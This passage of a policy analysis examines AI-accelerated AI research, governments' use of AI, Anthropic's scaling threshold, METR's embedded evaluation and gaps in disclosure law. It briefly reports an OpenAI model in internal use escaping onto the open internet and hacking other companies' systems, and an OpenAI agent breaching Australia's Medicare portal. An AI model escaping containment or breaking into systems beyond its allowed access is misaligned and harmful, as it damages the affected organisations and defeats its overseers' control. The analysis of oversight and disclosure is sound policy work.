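| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
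| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Erdil's 20% may be the most useful number here for an institution that has to plan. A flood agency would not ignore a one-in-five chance of a record flood within about two years.

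These forecasts also change quickly. In the spring, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and noted that the AI Futures Project's default model put takeoff roughly two years after that point. By November, METR's central estimate was well above 1.2. A public body that reviews its assumptions once a year could easily base its plans on a forecast that the forecaster has already dropped.

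### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

In most fields, steady progress takes more and more research effort, because researchers find the easier ideas first. AI research could escape this pattern if better AI supplies the extra effort. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more human researchers, more training compute or growth in any other outside input. In their model this happens when

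*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is how much algorithms improve for a given rise in research effort, *e* is how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and *c* is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. If the product of all three is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless people add more researchers or computers.

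In the paper, *r* is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year, and *c* is about 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The threshold for *e* is therefore 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. One point is the gap between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

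The actual figure appears to have been lower. Anthropic staff reported working about four times as fast with AI, after the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% a point, compounded, which is probably too high because people overestimate their own gains and labour is only one input to research. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues wrote in July that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". They think the gain per point is rising, so the past average may be a poor guide to the next model.

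By October, staff were reporting roughly twelvefold gains, a further tripling in six months. That tripling meets the 15% threshold only if the models improved by no more than seven or eight points over the same period, or about four if labour makes up half of research effort. At their earlier average rate, Anthropic's models would have gained about six points in that time, and at double that rate about twelve. So even these enthusiastic self-reports leave it unclear whether the loop can sustain itself.

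Computing power is the most disputed bottleneck. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that an explosion needs AI's self-improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and research labour to substitute well for the computing power used in experiments. If labour is a poor substitute, a million brilliant AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how well labour substitutes for computing power were inconclusive.

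Making existing AI researchers cheaper or faster is not enough to sustain the acceleration either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a formal model that separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The tasks that people still do eventually limit the gains from efficiency, as the bottleneck formula predicts. For the acceleration to continue, AI has to keep taking over new kinds of task.

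The easy gains may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can only reach the lower branches, some of which have little fruit left. For example, if a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, research can at most double its speed. Other algorithmic improvements pay off only in larger training runs, so researchers would still have to wait for more chips. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that progress will come in "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of research until another part holds it back.

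*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the speed-up in METR's November report counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, in which extra research labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. Davidson finds a milder view more plausible, in which computing power limits progress to several times today's pace. That limit offers institutions little reassurance, because it would still allow progress far faster than today's.

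*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. By one estimate, doubling that compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Labs also have good reason to give more chips to researchers who have become more productive. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, but few people there would probably agree. OpenAI's survey of its own researchers implies a gain of only about 1.3 times.

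Tadepalli's point about experiments is strong. If it is right, progress has still sped up, but part of the speed-up will last only while labs can keep buying chips at an unusual rate. A further speed-up over the next two years seems more likely than not, and a runaway one is possible but unproven.

### Fast labs, slow economy

Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 can still expect ordinary GDP growth that year. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect very capable AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Cotra suggests testing such views by asking how many years of progress at the old rate each calendar year would bring in fields like batteries, materials and robotics if AI could do all the intellectual work in them.

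Business leaders expect only small gains from AI over the next three years. In the executive survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, firms on average expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4% and their output by 0.8% in that period. Those expectations could be quite accurate even if AI labs are making very fast progress.

But slow adoption of AI across the economy could eventually slow the labs too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical loop and an economic one, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. If customers adopt AI slowly, labs earn less and must rely more on investors to pay for chips. Local opposition can also slow the labs. In the first three months of 2026, it led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States. Investors have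 been willing to pay well ahead of revenue, however, so slow adoption may take years to affect the labs.

If AI labs advance much faster than the rest of the economy, AI regulators will be affected first, since they have to judge new models as labs build them. Agencies that handle reports of software flaws would come soon after, because AI is improving fastest at work that can be checked, such as finding flaws. Grant and patent offices could get more applications even without further progress, since today's AI already makes documents easy to write. Drug regulators have somewhat longer for many products, because new medicines still have to go through trials in people.

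Labour institutions would probably face the wider effects last, although programmers and some other workers may need help much earlier. The speed of the change matters as much as its eventual size, because a faster change leaves workers less time to retrain and firms less time to create other jobs.

Slow progress also lets governments copy one another. Nagar and Eaves (2026) argue in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* that if AI develops gradually and spreads widely, countries can learn from those that handle it best. In a fast and concentrated transition, the United States and probably China would have to build new institutions first, with no working example to follow. Other governments might get their technical information months or years late.

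Institutions can watch for signs of which view is right. Narayanan told Cotra that he would change his views substantially if he saw evidence that labs were rapidly giving AI systems broad authority, such as to lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Cotra worries that labs may focus on speeding up AI research and neglect consumer products, in which case outsiders would see little until late.

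## Do governments get comparable gains from using AI themselves?

So far, governments mostly have not seen comparable gains. In the largest trials, government office staff reported saving about 20 to 30 minutes a day, or around 5% of their working time. At Anthropic, AI has probably at least doubled each researcher's output. The comparison is a little unfair to governments, because most of their published trials tested assistants from 2024. One American forecasting agency, however, has gained a great deal, largely because it finds out within days whether the AI was right.

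### Twenty-six minutes a day

At the end of September 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies a three-month licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, such as Word and Outlook. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). That is about 6% of a 7.4-hour day. An office that closes 100 cases a month could then close about 106, if its staff spent all the saved time on cases.

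The 26 minutes comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Staff chose a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts used the midpoint of each band, counting the top one as 60 minutes. Only 7,115 people answered, and 17% of them noticed no clear saving. If everyone who did not answer saved nothing, the average falls to about nine minutes. People can also be wrong about whether AI saves them time at all, as METR's 2025 trial with software developers showed.

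The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial and examined the use of its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, staff kept a diary of every task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators then counted as lost any time spent on output that nobody used or on tasks that staff did only because they had Copilot. After this adjustment, drafting documents still saved 1.3 hours a task, down from 1.5, but the saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to wasting 0.5.

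The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others. They were slower and worse at analysing data in Excel. They made slides faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5.

Differences in skill could explain results from so few people, but the Central Bank of Ireland found a similar split in a randomised trial with 143 staff. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports that staff using AI did a document task 17% better and 34% faster, but did a data task 12% worse and no faster.

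The Department for Business and Trade's pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot found no robust evidence that the time saved led to higher productivity, which Computing reported under the headline *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. But the evaluators said that this was not a key aim and that they had collected little data on it, so the pilot is weaker evidence about productivity than the headline suggests. Any gain may still have been small, since colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement and licence holders used it only about once per working day. Some used the time they saved for training or a lunchtime walk, which may have benefited them but would not reduce a backlog of work.

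### Newer evaluations

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions improved on these designs by adding a comparison group. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without it, adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Even that may be too high, because the licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by their peers, nobody had measured their work beforehand, and the times were again self-reported.

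Government programmers report larger time savings. In a trial of coding assistants with over 1,000 technical staff from 50 UK public bodies, they estimated that the tools saved them 56 minutes a day (Markson, 2025, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*).

The largest recent survey is from Japan, where the government is offering its own AI platform, Gennai, to about 180,000 staff. The Digital Agency, which runs Gennai, surveyed 6,439 people but asked only the 3,078 who used it at least weekly whether it had cut their working hours. They reported an average cut of 110 minutes a week, according to the Jiji Press story *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026). Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足* (2026) gives the full breakdown. If the others saved nothing, the average for all respondents is about 52 minutes a week. The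 most common reason for hardly using Gennai was not knowing how to use it.

| Trial | Period | Reported saving | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 12 public bodies, Copilot | Late 2024 | 26 minutes a day | 6% |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions, Copilot | October 2024 to March 2025 | 19 minutes a day | 4% |
| UK, coding assistants | Published September 2025 | 56 minutes a day | 13% |
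| Japan, Gennai, weekly users only | August to September 2026 | 110 minutes a week | 5% |

Japan's figure works out to 22 minutes a day, no more than British staff reported almost two years earlier, even though the models had become much better in between. The countries and tools differ, but similar figures are plausible because both groups were doing much the same thing, asking a chat assistant for a first draft. Larger gains seem to require offices to change how they work. One respondent in Japan described writing guidelines without a contractor in about three months, compared with six months to a year when the work was outsourced. Japan's Digital Agency added AI agents to Gennai only in October, after the survey, and plans to measure again in January.

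Evaluations also arrive too late to guide decisions about current tools. The Department for Business and Trade tested Redbox, an assistant it had developed, until March 2025. The evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out 18 months later, on 28 September 2026, two months after the government had replaced the department with a new one. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons grow about 32-fold in that time.

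### Why AI works for hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. It now ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives a town an extra day for work such as evacuating a hospital.

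A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses a supercomputer to solve physics equations for each box, one time step after another. DeepMind trained its model on decades of past weather and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. The model takes minutes to produce 50 possible scenarios for a storm, each up to 15 days long.

In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared forecasts from the 2026 season up to 6 September. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

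The center could trust the model so soon because it could check the forecasts against real storms itself, without relying on Google's claims. During a storm, forecasters issue a new forecast every six hours for points up to five days ahead, and later compare each one with where the storm went. A ten-day storm produces dozens of scored forecasts, so a single season provides good evidence. The center has scored its own forecasts and those of the models it uses this way for decades, and it publishes the results.

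The center also needed little reorganisation to use the new tool, unlike the factories in the electricity example. Forecasters were already comparing many models, which often disagree, and writing one official forecast from them. DeepMind's model gave them one more storm track to compare, and the older models kept running in case it failed.

Experts also stayed in charge. In October 2025, about 40 of the model's 50 runs showed Hurricane Melissa reaching Category 5, the strongest class. The forecaster on duty mentioned this in the center's public discussion and predicted very rapid strengthening, but was not ready to forecast a Category 5. Melissa did become one before it hit Jamaica, but the caution was reasonable because the model was in its first season.

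Lowry's comparison raises the possibility that people are now making the track forecasts worse. But part of one season is a small sample, and forecasters avoid sudden changes between forecasts, which confuse the public. They also decide on warnings, which requires knowing more than a storm's position. Still, if the model keeps beating the forecasters, the center should give it more weight, and it will be able to tell from its own records whether that was a mistake.

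### An assistant that is harder to mark

In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched an AI assistant called Elsa. The agency had already publicised a pilot in which one of its scientists took minutes to do review tasks that used to take three days. In July, CNN's *FDA's artificial intelligence is supposed to revolutionize drug approvals. It's making up studies* (2025) reported complaints from staff that Elsa invented research and that they had to double-check its answers. The agency replied that using Elsa was voluntary.

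Outsiders cannot tell from this whether Elsa improves drug reviews, and the FDA may not be able to tell either. If Elsa leaves a warning sign out of a summary and the reviewer misses it, the mistake may not be discovered until patients have taken the drug for years. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether a reviewer without Elsa would have done better. Finishing a three-day task in six minutes is a gain only if the answer is as good, and a drug review can't be checked within days the way a weather forecast can.

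The agency could test parts of the work, though. Staff can check whether a cited study exists. The FDA could also give old applications for drugs that later proved harmful to reviewers who don't know the history, and compare how often reviewers notice the problem with Elsa and without it. Elsa would have to work without records of what happened later. The test would take reviewers' time, but it would be far less harmful than discovering missed problems after patients are hurt.

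### What holds agencies back

Federal agencies are buying AI quickly and reportedly more than doubled their use of it between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO examined 13 purchases, including some at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

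Officials told GAO that they had trouble getting technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate contractors' proposals. Without these experts, an agency must rely largely on the seller's account of how good a product is. Officials also found the costs of AI hard to understand. The agencies did not regularly collect and share what they had learned, so one office may run into a contract problem that another has already solved.

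Government pay makes the shortage of experts worse. Most US civil servants cannot earn more than about $197,000 a year, or $760 per working day. Each day, the median OpenAI researcher uses AI that would cost about three times as much at list prices. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee noted in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that about half the roles advertised in the British civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled in 2024.

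The committee also reported that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated, and that about a third of the 72 riskiest had no funding for repairs. If an AI assistant can't reach the case files on these systems, it is of little use for working on them. The Government Digital Service warned that giving Copilot access can also cause problems, because it can search everything its user has permission to open and may reveal that people have access to files they shouldn't.

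Security rules further slow government use of AI, often for good reasons. Most organisations in the British trial kept Copilot off the internet. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade avoided using it because they were unsure what counted as sensitive. The department also kept developing its own tool, now called DBT Assist, partly to handle sensitive information. *From Redbox to Assist* (2026) describes the specific jobs the tool does, such as checking the quality of advice to ministers.

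Many staff go around these obstacles. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public workers in ten countries. In the EU, 65% used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The respondents came from an online panel and probably like technology more than most of their colleagues. Across all ten countries, around 80% of users said AI made them more productive, while only 29% said it had raised what was expected of them. Managers can't reorganise work around gains they don't know about, and the agency then gets the security risk without much of the benefit.

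### Is the gap itself a danger?

Lizka Vaintrob (2025) warns about slow government adoption of AI in *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A government that uses AI much less than the companies it oversees may understand too little, too slowly, to deal with the problems AI causes. After years of delay, a crisis could also force agencies to adopt powerful systems in a hurry, with no experience of their weaknesses and no time to secure them. Vaintrob recommends that governments remove needless barriers now, start with low-risk uses, and prepare for the possibility that adoption stays slow.

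The objection is that haste has the same dangers today. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that it had used AI to help write and that contained invented references. Government trials show the largest savings in drafting, and invented references are easy to miss in a well-written draft.

Hasty adoption can also make agencies dependent on the companies they regulate. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to sell its main business product to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. An agency that has rebuilt its work around the product will find it hard to refuse whatever price OpenAI sets next. Staff in Australia's 2024 Copilot trial also worried about "vendor lock-in", according to *Evaluation findings*, a report from the government's digital agency. A regulator would be in a worse position than other customers, because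 it might have to restrict a model that its own staff need.

Japan is trying to adopt AI quickly without such dependence. By September 2025, about 90% of its government agencies were using generative AI, most of them with general-purpose models from Amazon and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026). The cabinet's July 2026 AI plan calls for avoiding excessive dependence on particular companies or models, as quoted in the Digital Agency's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026). The agency has also chosen Japanese-made models for Gennai to protect the country's autonomy, according to its *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026). These models may be less capable, since the best ones come from elsewhere.

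Vaintrob's argument seems right for AI regulators, which will need AI to review all the evidence that labs produce. It is weaker for government as a whole, because Chen and Stratton's study suggests that ordinary firms are also far behind the labs. Agencies could start where they can check the results quickly, as the hurricane center did, and keep the old method running alongside the new one. They could also use a second supplier's model for a week of real work each year to test whether they can still switch.

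## Can regulators see how fast the labs are moving?

Regulators know little about how fast the labs are moving unless the labs choose to tell them. Much of the speed-up comes from labs using their models internally, before there is a product to test, and US law requires almost no disclosure about automated research. The best evidence so far comes from METR, which Anthropic invited in, but Anthropic's redactions kept much of that evidence from the public.

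### Models that customers never see

A lab can use a new model for its own research long before releasing it, and may never release it. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plans to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The date that matters for such a model is the day most employees could start using it. METR could place such models on a timeline only because Anthropic shared those dates, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

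*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, compares measurements of AI progress from inside and outside the labs. In August, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. METR's later estimate of a doubling relied partly on unreleased models.

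A voluntary US programme gives government testers access to new models up to 30 days before release, so they too might never see a model that has no release date.

### A threshold at double the old pace

The closest thing to a public alarm is a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety policy. The current version took effect on 8 July. SiliconANGLE quotes the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In Cotra's summary of the policy, two conditions have to hold:

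- Anthropic observes, or expects, overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Using the "fastest" earlier rate makes the test stricter. Progress had already sped up in 2024, so a company that compared itself with the slower years before then could report a doubling much sooner. The word "expects" loosens the test, because a company can meet it before any model shows the doubling.

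It is less clear how much of the doubling has to come from AI. METR's estimates imply that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, so Anthropic has not reached the threshold if only AI's contribution counts. It has reached the threshold if the overall pace counts and AI only has to be a plausible main cause. Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, appears to read it this way.

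Anthropic decides whether it has met the threshold. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot overrule the company. Anthropic can also change the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. Crossing the threshold does not stop anything by itself. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic commits at that point to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets for security, alignment, safeguards and policy.

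### From "not yet" to "met"

**15 July.** The period that the August risk report covers ended on this date, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

In mid-August, Anthropic published the report, writing that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, so careful readers had some warning that the estimate was uncertain. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

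In the first week of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated from figures in the report's private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

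On 10 November, Anthropic amended its S-1 to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The company's "yes" came 118 days after 15 July. At METR's latest estimate of the trend, AI time horizons roughly double in that time.

No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what a regulator would want to know. Anthropic answered "not yet" because it thought its estimate was probably too high. But a company that is just below two and still accelerating would normally expect to pass two soon, and the threshold covers expectations. Publishing the central estimate with a range would have avoided much of the dispute. An agency that read "just below two, and plausibly above it" in August could have started preparing then.

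The plainest public statement came in a document for investors, who can sue over misleading statements in it. No comparable law required Anthropic to tell an AI regulator the same thing.

### Outside evaluators with a desk at the lab

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six METR staff have company hardware and workspace, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

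METR had much weaker rights only weeks earlier. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 after Anthropic had a chance to edit the text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

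| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 tests, September | Answers to questions, scores on 212 benchmarks, 10 business days with the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal version of the August report | Could veto the review or redact any part; made no redactions |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
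| Embedded team, announced in October | Access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto; narrow redactions |

The November assessment shows how redaction can keep information from outsiders, even without a veto. Anthropic showed METR data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. That analysis would help an outsider judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

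METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's authority. Bank examiners work for the government and can demand records by law, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data during the assessment. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

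OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. If a delay lasts a few months, the lab may already be using a new model when the assessment of the old one is published. METR now works with both companies, so it could in principle compare their pace, but only if both let it publish enough.

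### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier labs to publish safety frameworks that also cover models the labs use only internally. Fist and colleagues point out that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a lab can honestly report that this risk is low without giving a figure for how fast its research is moving.

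The rules on reporting incidents also leave a lot out. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition covers only incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk. In 2026, an OpenAI model in internal use got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI reported the incident, though according to Fist and colleagues, neither state's law required it to.

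Three bills in Congress would require or protect more disclosure.

- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, covers models that a lab uses only internally. Among other things, a lab would have to report a model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report AI security weaknesses, violations of the law, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security.
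- The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would require regular confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. (It would also let the government block dangerous models.)

The words "when unprompted" could make the first bill miss most of the current speed-up. METR mainly describes people using AI to do research faster, and those people prompt the AI. Drafters who want to know about acceleration should ask for the increase in pace, whether or not anyone prompted the model.

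Whistleblower laws have a similar gap. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Someone who knows only that research is moving twice as fast as the public thinks might struggle to show either. Yet such people may be a regulator's best early source of information, and many lab employees are worried. More than 1,300 of them signed a letter in July asking the US government to help build the means to limit the speed of automated AI development.

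In January 2024 the federal government used the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, to privately collect information about frontier AI development. That September it proposed a permanent reporting requirement but never finalised it.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

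The government heard about the breach at least nine weeks after it happened, counting from the last day of June to the first day of September. SB 53 probably would not have shortened the delay, because minor effects fall well short of its definition of a critical incident. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline could have helped if the breach counted as critical and OpenAI knew about it at the time. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and Australia would have depended on American officials to pass it on.

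Australia's privacy law puts the main duty to report a data breach on the organisation that holds the data, which works badly if that organisation has not noticed the intruder. A better rule would require an AI developer to tell both the owner of the affected system and a regulator. It would also need to require reasonable monitoring, because a deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach gives companies a reason not to look for one.

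Regulators would depend on a lab even more to report a doubling of its research speed than to report a breach, because only the breach leaves traces on somebody else's computers.

### What outsiders would need to know

Fist and colleagues list five kinds of information that would help policymakers and the public follow automated research.

- **The state of AI in general.** This includes how well internal models handle long or messy tasks, how their abilities grow with more resources, and how much each part of training contributes to progress.
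- **AI's skill at AI research.** Benchmarks could cover engineering, designing and running experiments, and managing research, such as setting a team's direction.
- **Each company's own automation.** Examples are changes in research staff and AI use, how often people check AI's work, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones.
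- **Risk management and incidents.** Outsiders need to know what safety measures a company has promised, what it has done, and what has gone wrong.
- **Model behaviour specifications.** These documents set out the values and rules that a company trains its models to follow.

Labs disclose most information about their pace voluntarily, partially or not at all. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, includes internal data the company had not previously reported. Such posts are useful, but the company chooses which measures to publish and when, so a regulator cannot count on the same figure next quarter or a comparable one from a rival.

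Fist and colleagues would make only the last two kinds of disclosure compulsory and leave the rest to persuasion and industry norms. This may be too cautious, because the best measures of acceleration are in the third group, which would stay voluntary. Fist and colleagues would partly fill that gap by placing CAISI staff inside the labs. A law requiring labs to give CAISI a few figures from the third group would be an easier first step, and it would not depend on whether a lab agreed to host anyone.

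### Should the evidence stay secret?

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. People who worry about fast AI progress have good reason to take the second concern seriously, because publishing a better way to automate research could speed up every lab, including those that take less care. Anthropic also says that some safety information could help malicious actors.

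Fist and colleagues reply that most frontier labs in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical facts. They think the public interest in knowing how far each lab has automated its research outweighs commercial concerns, but they would allow exceptions for breakthroughs unknown to foreign companies.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a different case for publication. Labs find it hard, legally and socially, to share detailed information with competitors in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety practices from what each publishes. Publication also lets outside scientists contribute, who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from speed. It helps people judge the evaluators too, because nobody can easily tell a careful investigation from a friendly one if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.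 The redactions in METR's assessment create some of this problem, even though METR has been open about them.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for methods than for measurements. A training recipe would help a rival, but a rival could not learn how to reach 1.97 from the number alone. Publishing the number might encourage rivals to automate more, but the labs' own public posts already do that. Anthropic's private statement about plausibly exceeding two also described no method. It became public in November and would have been just as safe to publish in August.

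A lab could also share sensitive evidence with the government without revealing it to rivals, by giving it to CAISI in confidence and publishing only the estimate, its range and the general reasons for it. CAISI would need good security, since a leak would do the harm that Anthropic fears. It would also need staff who could interpret the evidence, a task METR found hard even with extensive access.

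Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could get lawmakers the full assessment, but only for one company and one period. To track the labs' pace, a regulator would need the same few figures from every frontier lab several times a year.

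## Can regulators act before the facts change?

A government can act within days if it already has the necessary power, as the United States showed in June 2026. Getting a new power takes much longer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Models can improve a great deal in that time. The agencies that would apply the rules are also small.

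### Staff, money and powers

| Body | People | Money | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Budget covers roughly 33 | About $15 million a year | None; tests models by agreement |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year in 2025 ($88 million) | None; tests models by agreement |
| European AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, many of them working on other things | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand information, test models, order a recall and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

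The American and British bodies see new models because developers let them. The European AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate, but its staff also promote AI in Europe and help apply the rest of the AI Act.

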